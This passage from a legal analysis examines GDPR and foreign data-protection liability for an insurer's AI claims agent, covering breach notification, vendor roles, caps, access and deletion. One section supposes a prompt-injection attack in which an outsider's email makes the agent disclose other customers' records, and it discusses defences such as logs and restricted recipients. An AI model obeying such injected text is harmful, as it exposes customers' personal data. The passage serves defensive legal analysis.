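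The companies then divide the compensation between themselves under Article 82(5). If the insurer paid the claimant €2,000 and the vendor bears 70% of the responsibility, the vendor owes the insurer €1,400. If the claimant had sued the vendor instead, the vendor could have reclaimed €600 from the insurer. However rich the vendor is, it owes the claimant nothing if it followed its instructions and met its own duties as a processor.

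A person claiming compensation must prove an infringement, damage, and a causal link between them. In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), a German lawyer kept receiving advertising from a legal database after he had objected. The CJEU, the EU's Court of Justice, held that an infringement alone does not give a right to compensation. The damage need not be serious, and even a brief loss of control over personal data can be enough if the person shows that she actually suffered damage from it. National courts set the amount of compensation and may not use the criteria for fines to calculate it.

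### When a regulator can fine the insurer for its vendor's conduct

Fines are in addition to compensation. The maximum fine for breaking the rules on security and notification is €10 million or 2% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum rises to €20 million or 4% for violating the basic principles, data subjects' rights or the transfer rules.

The leading case on fining a controller for its processor's conduct, C-683/21, concerned a Lithuanian app for monitoring people exposed to COVID-19. The national public health centre asked a company to develop the app but never signed a contract, bought the app or authorised its release. The company released it anyway, and each side later said the other was the controller. The CJEU (2023) held that the centre could be a controller unless it had expressly objected before the release, because the app served the centre's purposes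 and the centre had helped shape the app's questions.

The Court also held that regulators can fine a controller only if it infringed the GDPR intentionally or negligently. That includes a company that could not have been unaware that its conduct was an infringement, even if its management knew nothing about it. On the same condition, a regulator can fine a controller for processing that a processor carried out on its behalf. It cannot do so if the processor:

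- used the data for its own purposes
- processed them in a way incompatible with the framework or detailed arrangements that the controller had set
- processed them in such a way that nobody could reasonably consider the controller to have consented

If the model vendor, as processor, secretly trained on the insurer's claims, it would count as a controller and answer for that processing itself, so the regulator would have to pursue the vendor. The regulator could fine the insurer if the vendor stored certificates only because the insurer had left storage on.

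Guild (2024), in *When EU Data Protection Meets AI Tools*, reads the judgment as the Court's first on responsibility for AI tools, although it never mentions AI. That is a stretch, since the case concerned an app that asked people questions, but the reasoning applies to agents too. An organisation does not escape responsibility for software just because somebody else built and ran it. The exceptions, though, concern processors that exceed their instructions. If the insurer runs the agent itself and the agent does something unexpected, no processor has done so, and the exceptions do not help the insurer.

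### Who has to prove that security was good enough

In July 2019 the media reported that attackers had broken into the systems of Bulgaria's National Revenue Agency and that data on millions of people were on the internet. Many of those people sued because they feared someone would misuse the data. The CJEU's press release *Cybercrime* (2023) summarises the Court's answers in the resulting case, C-340/21.

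The GDPR requires appropriate security measures, not perfect ones, so a breach alone does not prove that security was inadequate. But the controller has to prove that its measures were appropriate. According to the CJEU's judgment, a national court first identifies the risks, including their likelihood and severity. It then checks whether the measures matched those risks, given the state of the art and the cost. The court must look at how the measures worked in practice and cannot treat an expert's report as automatically decisive. Our insurer therefore could not rely only on its vendor's audit certificate.

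A controller can be liable even when criminals carried out the attack, unless it shows that no failure of its own contributed to the damage. The victims' fear that their data will be misused can count as damage if the court finds it well founded.

Lawyers have debated whether Article 82 also requires fault. As the blog Conflict of Laws points out, the Court considered only causation in C-340/21, but a week later, in C-667/21, it held that liability depends on fault, which the law presumes. The fault requirement probably makes little difference for security failures, since a controller that took appropriate measures has not broken the security rules.

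### Who must notify whom

Under Article 33, a processor must tell the controller about a breach "without undue delay". The controller must notify its regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. It can supply missing details later. If the risk is high, Article 34 also requires the controller to tell the people affected without undue delay. There are exceptions, such as when encryption makes the data unreadable.

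In its guidelines on breach notification, the EDPB treats a controller as aware of a processor's breach once the processor has informed it. If the processor takes ten days to report a breach, the controller's 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator starts on day ten, though the processor may by then have broken its own duty to report without undue delay.

The pending Digital Omnibus may relax these rules. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) shows that the Commission's proposal would extend the deadline for reporting breaches to 96 hours and require notification only of those likely to create a high risk. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) reports that the member states also want longer deadlines and a review of which breaches companies must report, but that no obligation has changed yet.

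Under the current rules, three events in the insurer's pipeline would play out as follows:

| Event | Notices | Who is likely to pay |
|---|---|---|
| The agent emails the certificate to the wrong person | Insurer to regulator within 72 hours, and to the claimant if the risk is high | Insurer |
| Hostile text makes the agent disclose records | The same, for every customer whose records got out | Insurer, unless it proves that its security was appropriate |
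| Attackers breach the tracing provider | Provider to insurer without undue delay; insurer to regulator within 72 hours of hearing, and to claimants if the risk is high | Either company at first; the provider in the end, if its security failed |

### The certificate goes to the wrong person

Suppose the agent takes an address from an old email thread and sends the certificate to another customer with a similar name. Because the certificate contains a diagnosis, the insurer should normally notify the regulator and the claimant. It should also immediately ask the recipient to delete the email and confirm whether anyone opened it.

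Whether the recipient read the personal data could affect a claim for compensation. In *MediaMarktSaturn* (C-687/21, 2024), employees of a German electronics shop gave a customer's documents to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour. The CJEU held that a purely hypothetical risk of misuse is not damage, such as when the recipient never learned what the documents contained.

The model vendor will rarely have to pay for such an error, because a wrong address in the model's output does not necessarily mean that the vendor breached its processor duties under the GDPR. Blaming the agent is unlikely to help the insurer either. In *juris*, the company blamed an employee who had ignored its instructions, and the Court held that this was not enough to escape liability. An agent is not an employee, but blaming software that the insurer chose and configured can hardly be a better defence.

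If a hosted framework mixed up two customers' sessions, however, that would probably be a security failure by the host. The host would then have to inform the insurer and would be liable too.

The AEPD lists automatic emails among the risks to confidentiality and recommends making certain agent actions reversible. Nobody can reliably take back a sent email, but the framework could hold each one for ten minutes before sending it, or block emails to any address that does not match the customer's record.

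### Hostile text makes the agent disclose records

Suppose an outsider emails the insurer text that the model treats as an instruction, an attack called prompt injection, and the agent sends the outsider other customers' records. The insurer has to tell the regulator roughly how many people and records are involved, which it can only do if it has logs of what the agent opened and sent. An insurer that kept no logs, to protect its customers' privacy, might have to warn every customer.

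C-340/21 decides most of the liability question. The AEPD described prompt injection in its February 2026 paper, so the insurer could hardly call the attack unforeseeable. A court would probably ask whether the agent could read outside emails, open sensitive records and send data without a person's approval. The AEPD's "rule of 2" forbids that combination, and the insurer would struggle to defend its security if it had allowed it. If the agent could open only one claim file and write only to known addresses, the insurer would have a much better case, even though the attack succeeded.

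A vendor whose model followed hostile text would be liable only if a court found that the vendor's own security fell short, for instance because it had switched off a filter it had promised to run. If a hosted framework was supposed to block unknown recipients and did not, its host would be an obvious party to share liability.

### Attackers breach the tracing provider

If attackers copy certificates from the traces because the provider neglected its security, the provider is liable for breaking its own duty under Article 32. The claimant may never have heard of the provider, so they will probably sue the insurer.

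The insurer will find it hard to avoid liability. In C-340/21, the Court held that the controller must prove its security was adequate, including for processing carried out on its behalf. The insurer may therefore have to prove that the provider's measures were adequate as well as its own. If it had sent whole certificates to the provider only because nobody changed a default setting, it would also be partly at fault. An insurer that had checked the provider carefully and removed diagnoses from the traces might still have to pay the claimant, but could then try to recover the full amount from the provider.

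If the provider was a sub-processor of the company hosting the framework, the insurer can claim from the host instead, but it will recover little if the host is a start-up with no money.

### How notice of the Mixpanel breach travelled

Mixpanel analysed how people used OpenAI's website for developers. On 9 November 2025 it became aware that an attacker had exported data from its systems. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, and shared the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI published its notice the next day, 17 days after Mixpanel discovered the breach, and began contacting the affected organisations, administrators and users.

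OpenAI does not give the date of Mixpanel's first message, so we can't tell from its account whether Mixpanel reported promptly or when OpenAI's own 72 hours began. They had certainly begun by the time OpenAI received the dataset, though a message that a supplier is investigating may not be enough to start the clock. On 19 December OpenAI clarified that the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users, and said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

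The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account numbers, but no prompts, answers or API keys. If one of the insurer's developers had used the website, the attacker might have obtained her name and email address, but not the claimant's certificate. OpenAI was probably the controller for this account data, so notifying the regulator was its job, not the insurer's.

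The insurer would still have had a reason to act. OpenAI warned that attackers could use the data for phishing (sending fake messages to obtain passwords or keys). An attacker who knows which employee has an OpenAI account can send her a convincing email in OpenAI's name, and a stolen key might give access to stored claims. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would tighten security requirements for all its suppliers.

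If the dataset had contained traces of claims, the insurer could have learned of the breach only after two companies had passed on the news. The insurer can shorten the wait by requiring, in each data processing agreement, that the supplier send a first notice within a fixed period, such as 24 hours, even if it does not yet know what the attacker took.

### What liability caps and indemnities change

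A liability cap in the contract between the insurer and its vendor does not reduce what the claimant can recover, because she has not signed that contract. The cap matters afterwards, when the company that paid her tries to claim the money back from the other. Article 82 does not expressly prevent companies from limiting that claim between themselves.

Business software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose the tracing provider loses the records of 20,000 claimants, the courts award each of them €100, and the insurer pays the full €2 million. If the provider was entirely to blame, Article 82(5) would let the insurer reclaim all of it. But if the contract has such a cap and the insurer pays €50,000 a year for the service, the insurer gets back only €50,000 and bears the other €1.95 million.

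| Question | Under the GDPR | Under a typical capped contract |
|---|---|---|
| How much can the claimant recover? | Her full damage, from any company responsible | The same |
| How much can the insurer reclaim? | The share that matches the supplier's responsibility | That share, up to the cap |
| Who pays if a sub-processor fails? | The processor is fully liable to the insurer | The processor, up to the cap |

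An indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses from certain claims. The indemnities that AI vendors advertise mostly cover copyright claims. Some contracts also require the customer to indemnify the vendor against claims about the data the customer submitted. The insurer should therefore check whether either clause mentions data breaches, and ask for a separate, higher liability cap that includes the cost of notifying people.

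DAC Beachcroft expects Case C-683/21 to interest companies that negotiate liability clauses, because a controller may be fined for its processor's conduct. National law determines whether the controller can pass on the fine by contract. Standard contractual clauses for sending data abroad have their own liability rules, which the rest of the contract may not contradict. It is doubtful whether a general cap can limit liability for breaching those clauses.

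### An access request, copy by copy

The claimant can ask the insurer for a copy of all her data even if nothing has leaked. The insurer normally has one month to reply. Its reply must include the copies that its processors hold, and the processors must help.

The claim file and the mailbox are easy to search. The agent's memory is harder to search, because a note reading "dengue, Phuket, paid in full" does not contain her name. The AEPD wants developers to design memory and logs from the start so that people can exercise all their rights. The simplest way for the insurer to do this is to attach the claim number to every note, session and trace.

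The traces also record each time the agent opened her file. In *Pankki S* (C-579/21, 2023), the Court held that a bank customer was entitled to know when and why staff had looked at his data, but not normally which employees had looked. The AEPD says that prompts written by staff may fall under a justified access request, so the claimant may be able to read a claims handler's prompt such as "check if she is exaggerating". Before sending anything, the insurer has to protect other people's rights, for example by removing the friend's passport number.

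The insurer can retrieve the responses and files it has stored with the model vendor, but it usually cannot search the vendor's abuse logs. If the insurer keeps the ID of each request it sends, it can help the vendor find the right entries. If the vendor is a controller for its abuse monitoring, the claimant can also ask the vendor directly, though it may answer that it cannot tell which entries concern her.

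The insurer can tell the claimant that it used her claim for training. If it still has the training example, it can send her that too. The trained model itself contains no file that anyone could copy for her.

### Where deletion is routine and where it is disputed

A year later, the claimant asks the insurer to delete everything. Article 17 gives her that right in several cases, including when the insurer no longer needs the data, when it processed the data unlawfully, and when she has withdrawn the consent it relied on and it has no other legal basis. The insurer may keep what it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. These exceptions will often justify keeping the claim file for some years, but not the extra copies the agent made while handling the claim.

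| Copy | Can she have it deleted? |
|---|---|
| Claim file | Often not until legal storage duties and time limits for lawsuits have ended |
| Memory notes, session history and traces | Yes, routinely, including earlier versions |
| Responses and files stored with the vendor | Yes, routinely |
| Vendor's abuse logs | Disputed, if the vendor claims reasons of its own to keep them |
| Training examples | Yes, routinely, if the insurer can find them |
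| Model parameters | Disputed |

The insurer must also make sure that the deleted data do not come back, since the agent could later reread the claim file and write a new memory note about her. Under Article 19, the insurer must tell every recipient about the deletion, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, and name the recipients if she asks. The airline would learn of the deletion this way, but as a controller it decides what to do with its own booking records.

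Personal data is hardest to delete from model parameters. The most reliable method is to retrain the model without her file. For a small model fine-tuned on 5,000 claims, the insurer could do this on a fixed schedule, leaving out everyone who has asked for deletion since the last run. For a vendor's general model, retraining for one person would be extremely expensive.

The vendor might instead use "machine unlearning", a group of techniques that adjust a trained model to reduce the influence of particular examples, but their success is hard to verify. The vendor could also filter out answers that mention the claimant, which would protect her from curious users but leave the model's parameters unchanged.

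Whether she has a right to any of this depends on whether the parameters contain her personal data. Hamburg's regulator takes the view that they do not, so there is nothing to delete. Under the EDPB's case-by-case approach they may, and Article 17 would then apply. The article's wording gives little support to a vendor arguing that retraining is disproportionate. It allows for technology and cost only in Article 17(2), which applies when a controller has made data public and must tell others about the erasure request. The duty to erase the data has no such limit.

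## How do other countries divide the same responsibilities?

Many data protection laws distinguish between a company that handles data for a customer and one that receives data for its own use, but they draw the line in different places. Suppose our insurer handled the same claim in California, South Korea, Japan or the United Kingdom, and its model vendor wanted to use the medical certificate for more than answering the prompt. Under the GDPR, the vendor would be a controller for any purpose of its own.

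### What a Californian service provider may do with its customer's data

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) applies mainly to larger businesses. It calls a vendor that processes personal information for such a business a "service provider", while most other outside recipients are "third parties". Giving data to a third party in return for money or another benefit counts as a sale, which consumers can opt out of. Unlike the GDPR, the CCPA does not generally require a legal basis for each use of data.

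The contract matters more in California than in the EU. Under the CCPA's regulations, a vendor without a written contract containing the required terms is not a service provider. In the EU, working without a contract is illegal, but the vendor's role still depends on what it does.

Prighter's *Service Providers and Contractors* reproduces the regulations' list of what a service provider may do with the data. The provider may use it for the purposes named in the contract and may hire subcontractors. It may also use the data internally to build or improve the services it provides to that business, even if the contract does not mention this. The provider must not use the data to perform services for anyone else, according to the rule quoted in myctrl.tools' *7050(a)(3)*.

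In one of the regulations' examples, a company that sends marketing emails for a shop may study how the shop's customers react to them, use what it learns to improve its service, and offer the improved service to everyone. It may not use the shop's address list to send emails for another business.

By the same reasoning, a model vendor could use the insurer's receipts to train a component that reads receipts, then sell the improved component to other insurers. In the EU, the vendor would be a controller for that training. In California, it could remain a service provider, and if the contract did not mention improvement, the regulations would allow the training. An insurer that wants to prevent this needs a contract that prohibits it, such as those OpenAI and Anthropic offer.

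Training a general language model is harder to justify under this rule, because the vendor would have to show that the training improves the service it provides to the insurer. That is difficult if the vendor uses the certificate to build an unrelated new product. Since 2025, the CCPA has also stated that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. If the model can reproduce the claimant's diagnosis, the vendor arguably uses her information whenever it runs that model for another customer.

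An insurer is a slightly awkward example here, because California's Insurance Code covers much of the data that insurers collect to handle claims, and the CCPA applies to the rest. These rules would apply more fully to an airline or hotel that used the same agent.

### When the ability to use a call is enough

A vendor that follows the CCPA can still face a lawsuit under the California Invasion of Privacy Act (CIPA), a 1967 law that prohibits outsiders from listening in on a communication without the consent of everyone involved. People can sue for $5,000 per violation. A company cannot wiretap its own calls, so these cases often depend on whether its AI vendor is its tool or a separate listener.

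In *Ambriz v. Google*, customers who had phoned Verizon and other companies sued Google over its Cloud Contact Center AI, which can talk to callers or support a human agent during the call. Top Class Actions (2025) reports that the court dismissed the first complaint because of an exemption for telephone companies and their agents. After the customers amended it, the court refused to dismiss the case on 10 February 2025.

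The judge applied the "capability test". Goodwin's *AI Voice Products Subject to California Invasion of Privacy Claims* (2025) traces the test to *Javier v. Assurance IQ*, a 2023 decision by the same federal district court. Under this test, a vendor is a third party if its technology could use the data for the vendor's own benefit, even if the vendor never does. Other judges in California have asked whether the vendor actually used the data, which is closer to the European approach.

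The judge found evidence of this capability in Google's terms of service, which gave Google a conditional right to use the data. She thought it illogical for a company to grant itself a right to do something it could not do. Her reasoning could be a problem for vendors that promise not to train on business data "unless the customer allows it". A European regulator would probably regard that promise as a sign that the vendor is a processor, at least until the customer allows training. Under the capability test, a lawyer could cite the same promise to argue that the vendor is able to train on the data.

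However, the court only decided that the case could continue. It assumed the customers' allegations were true and did not find that Google had misused any calls.

Later rulings have gone both ways. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow*, a customer phoned a Domino's restaurant and an AI assistant took the order. The court let the case proceed. In *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025), Squire Patton Boggs sees a particular risk for companies that train models on real conversations. In January 2026 a federal court in Illinois dismissed *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, although the plaintiff could try again. Holland & Knight (2026) explain that the court distinguished the case from those where the interception served a separate business aim, such as targeted advertising. In June 2026 a judge in the same district as *Ambriz* ruled in favour of Papa John's and its call-centre supplier. Loeb & Loeb's *Defeating the CIPA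 Call-Recording Wave* (2026) describes that ruling as a fundamental shift for call centres, though the firm writes for lawyers who defend such cases.

Plaintiffs who rely on the capability test may also be unable to show enough harm to sue in federal court. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (2025), a federal appeals court held that routine tracking of a website visitor did not cause enough harm because it had not collected anything embarrassing or otherwise private. *The Collapse of Capability Theory* (2025) argues that defendants will now claim that a mere ability to misuse data is not enough harm either. This argument would help a vendor that transcribes pizza orders more than one that hears about a caller's dengue fever, because the medical information is more private.

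The insurer's vendor faces less risk because our claimant sent an email. The part of CIPA at issue in *Ambriz* covers communications in transit, and the agent reads her message after it has arrived. *Ambriz* would apply much more directly if the agent answered the insurer's phone calls.

### South Korea and the KakaoPay score

South Korean law distinguishes between entrusting data to a company and providing it to a third party. The Asia Business Daily's *Did KakaoPay Illegally Transfer Information to Alipay?* reports that only the latter requires the data subject's consent.

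South Korea's Supreme Court distinguished entrustment from provision to a third party in a 2017 judgment about the supermarket chain Homeplus. In an entrustment, the data serve the work and interests of the company that hands them over. The recipient works under that company's supervision and has no interest of its own in the data apart from its fee. If the transfer serves the recipient's work and interests, it is provision to a third party.

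KakaoPay, a South Korean payment app, has tested this distinction in court. Apple let customers pay in its App Store with KakaoPay and hired the payment company Alipay to connect the systems. Alipay also calculated a score for each customer, predicting whether the account would hold enough money. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's Defeat*, Apple used the score to decide whether to approve a payment and whether to bill purchases separately or together.

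According to PIPC (2025), the South Korean regulator's account of its decision, KakaoPay sent Alipay three batches of data covering about 16 million users between April and July 2018, so that Alipay could build the scoring model. From June 2019 to May 2024, it sent data every day, on about 40 million people in total. These included Android users, although the score was for Apple's store.

On 22 January 2025 the PIPC fined KakaoPay 5.97 billion won (about $4.2 million) for sending the data abroad without proper consent. It fined Apple 2.4 billion won for not telling users that it had entrusted their data to Alipay. It also ordered Alipay to destroy the scoring model, because Alipay had built it from unlawfully provided data.

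KakaoPay argued that it had merely outsourced the calculation of the score to Alipay. The Seoul Administrative Court rejected this on 11 June 2026, holding that Alipay worked for Apple, so KakaoPay had provided its users' data to a third party. *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay* (Sung, 2026) reports that users had consented to identity checks and billing, which did not cover the score. The court also cited the data on people who did not use Apple's services. KakaoPay has appealed.

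The companies' roles therefore depended on whom Alipay was working for. Similarly, if our insurer sent its whole customer file to an analytics company that an airline had hired to build a fraud score, the insurer could not call that company its own contractor just because it sent the data directly.

South Korean financial companies fear that the ruling will make ordinary outsourcing count as provision to third parties whenever a supplier uses its own algorithm. The court's reasoning does not go that far, since Apple used the score for its own decisions and much of the data was unconnected to Apple. But the regulator, the PIPC, made a broader argument. Kang (2026), in *Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized*, reports that it treated the raw data Alipay received as equivalent to the scores Apple saw. If the appeal court adopts that view, a company could be "providing" data to a client that only receives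 a result.

### DeepSeek's prompts and the rules for agents

The PIPC's other well-known case concerned prompts sent to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that launched its chatbot in South Korea in January 2025. Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025) reports that within a month of the launch, DeepSeek had sent user data to three companies in China and one in the United States. One of them, Volcano Engine, a subsidiary of the Chinese technology group ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts.

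DeepSeek said it used Volcano Engine's cloud service to fix security weaknesses and improve the app. The PIPC replied that this work did not require the contents of prompts, and in April 2025 it recommended that DeepSeek destroy the prompts it had transferred, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Sanctioned by PIPC for Unauthorized Overseas Transfer of Data*. DeepSeek blocked further transfers of prompts on 10 March according to that article, or on 10 April according to the Reuters report reproduced by Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. It also added a way for users to keep their prompts out of training.

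An official acknowledged that services such as ChatGPT also send data abroad, but he says in Daum's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) that DeepSeek differed because it had neither informed users nor obtained permission. For our insurer, the finding on necessity matters more. Even if a supplier is a genuine contractor, the insurer should not send it a medical certificate when technical data is enough to fix the fault.

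South Korea does not yet have guidance on the roles in an agent pipeline. The PIPC plans to publish a guide to agents by the end of 2026, and in preparation researchers interviewed 15 organisations that develop or use AI. *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대* (Choi, 2026) reports that eight of them said the law was unclear on the roles and liability of the companies involved, which was the most common answer. Six mentioned how long to keep conversation logs and long-term memory. Kim Byoung-pil, the KAIST professor who presented the results, also wants the guide to discuss the legal basis for sending data to a model or tool that an agent chooses itself.

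The rules on training are about to change. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that lets organisations use personal data for AI development without consent and beyond the original purpose. Bang (2026), in *AI에이전트 시대, 프라이버시보호는?*, lists the conditions:

- the organisation collected the data lawfully
- pseudonymised or anonymous data would not be enough
- there is a public interest or social need
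- the organisation adopts stronger safeguards
- the PIPC approves the project

The amendment takes effect on 9 March 2027. Park (2026) reports in *AI 개발에 개인정보 이용 시 책임자 지정* that a draft decree published in November would also require organisations to appoint a person responsible for the data and to destroy it once they no longer need it.

IAPP's *Trusting the regulator, not the rules* (2026) calls the amendment a structural decision about where trust lies. Europe leaves companies to assess compatibility themselves and risk a fine if they are wrong, while South Korea will have the regulator decide in advance. An advance decision gives companies more certainty if the PIPC can examine each project properly. A model that detects organised insurance fraud might meet the public-interest condition, but making better products possible probably would not be enough to qualify a vendor's general model.

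### Japan's warning about prompts

Japan's Act on the Protection of Personal Information normally requires a company to get consent before giving personal data to a third party. The company does not need consent to entrust data to a contractor, because the law does not treat the contractor as a third party. The company must supervise the contractor, which may use the data only for the entrusted work. Japan's regulator also says in its guidance that the contractor may not match one client's data with data about the same people from another source.

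In June 2023 the regulator applied these ideas to generative AI. It warned businesses that they may break the law if they enter personal data into a prompt without consent and the provider uses the data for anything other than producing the answer. It told them to check that the provider does not use such data for machine learning.

This gives a simple test for when the vendor stops working for its customer. If the vendor reads the certificate and drafts the decision, the insurer can argue that it has entrusted the work. If the vendor trains on the certificate, the insurer has probably disclosed it to a third party and needed the claimant's consent. Unlike the Californian rule, the warning does not distinguish between improving the insurer's own service and improving everyone's. It is also less clear about abuse logs, which are used neither to produce the answer nor to train the model.

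Some cloud services fall outside this division. Under the regulator's guidance, a hosting company is not considered to receive personal data if its contract says it will not handle the data and it controls access accordingly. A model vendor would find it hard to rely on this exception because its servers must process the certificate's text to answer.

The entrustment rule does not by itself cover a recipient outside Japan. The insurer generally needs the claimant's consent unless the vendor is in a country whose data protection Japan recognises as equivalent, such as an EU member state, or has committed to equivalent protection. An insurer in Tokyo that uses a US vendor will usually rely on the vendor's contract for that commitment.

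A large reform will loosen some of these rules. Parliament passed it on 10 July 2026, and most of it must take effect within two years of its promulgation a week later (Watanabe, 2026, *令和8年改正個人情報保護法*). The reform creates an exception for "producing statistics and the like", which the regulator has said can include AI development that amounts to producing statistics. It also adds specific rules for entrusted businesses, introduces administrative surcharges and increases penalties.

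The statistics exception was the most disputed part of the bill. According to Watanabe's *令和８年改正個人情報保護法案 国会審議状況のご報告* (2026), it would let companies obtain and share even medical histories with names and addresses attached, without consent. Another newsletter from his law firm, Miyake's *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成AI* (2026), notes that the bill doesn't mention generative AI but will affect how companies collect training data, fine-tune models and outsource the work.

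For our claimant, this could be a bigger change than anything in the EU's Digital Omnibus. Her insurer might be able to share her certificate for training without asking her, if the training counts as producing statistics. Training a model to estimate the average cost of a dengue claim fits that description well, but training a language model that might repeat her diagnosis to a stranger does not. Cases in between will depend on the detailed rules. Until the exception takes effect, the 2023 warning is the safer guide.

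### The United Kingdom's new list of compatible purposes

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including its definitions of controller and processor. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 did not change those definitions, so a model vendor that trains on personal data for its own purposes is still a controller. The ICO assumes the same division of roles in its January 2026 report on AI agents.

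What the Act changed is the rule on reusing data. Since February 2026, a new Article 8A in the UK GDPR has set out the compatibility test. The factors are much the same as in the EU, but the article also lists cases in which a new purpose automatically counts as compatible:

- the data subject has consented to it
- it is scientific research, archiving in the public interest or statistics, with the required safeguards
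- it serves to make sure, or to show, that processing follows the data protection principles
- it meets a condition in a new annex, for example responding to an emergency or detecting crime
- it is necessary for certain public objectives, and legislation or another rule of law authorises it

No item on this list covers commercial AI training as such. If the controller originally relied on consent to collect the data, the list is narrower, and the controller must usually ask for consent again.

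Vendors have the most scope to reuse personal data when the purpose is research. The Act defines scientific research as any research that "can reasonably be described as scientific", including commercial research and technological development. A vendor that studies how well models read medical handwriting could therefore claim that its work is compatible, even if it hopes to profit from the results. Routine retraining of a commercial product would be much harder to describe as scientific.

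The Act also states that processing is not lawful merely because it is compatible with the original purpose. The insurer therefore needs a legal basis for the new use as well. In the EU, whether compatibility is enough is still unsettled.

The Act also makes clear that the compatibility test compares a new use with the purposes for which that particular controller collected the data. A vendor that obtains claim files to train a model could argue that it has no test to pass because training is its original purpose. The insurer must still justify handing over the files.

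The vendor's easier route to compatibility would often be unavailable for health data, such as those in a medical certificate. UK law lets insurers process health data without explicit consent where this is necessary to administer a claim and meets certain conditions, but training a vendor's model does not serve that purpose. The separate condition for research requires the research to be in the public interest.

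### The insurer's pipeline under each system

The table covers the rules for an insurer established in each place, excluding special insurance laws. "Consent" means the claimant's consent. The Japanese and South Korean entries describe the law before the reforms take effect.

| Part of the pipeline | California | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor only answers prompts | Service provider, if the contract has the required terms | Entrusted company; no consent | Entrusted company; no consent if the vendor is in Japan | Processor |
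| Vendor keeps logs to detect misuse | Can remain a service provider when it looks for fraud or illegal activity | Unsettled | Unsettled | Probably controller when it enforces its own policy |
| Vendor improves its product for all customers | Can remain a service provider | Probably third party; consent | Probably third party; consent | Controller; insurer must show compatibility |
| Vendor trains a general model on medical certificates | Disputed; probably third party if the training does not improve the insurer's service | Third party; consent | Third party; consent | Controller; health data are the main obstacle |
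| Agent queries the airline | Third party | Third party; normally consent | Third party; normally consent | Separate controller |
| Vendor is in another country | No general restriction on transfers | Notice for entrusted work; usually separate consent for provision | Consent, unless the country or vendor offers equivalent protection | Needs a legal route for the transfer |
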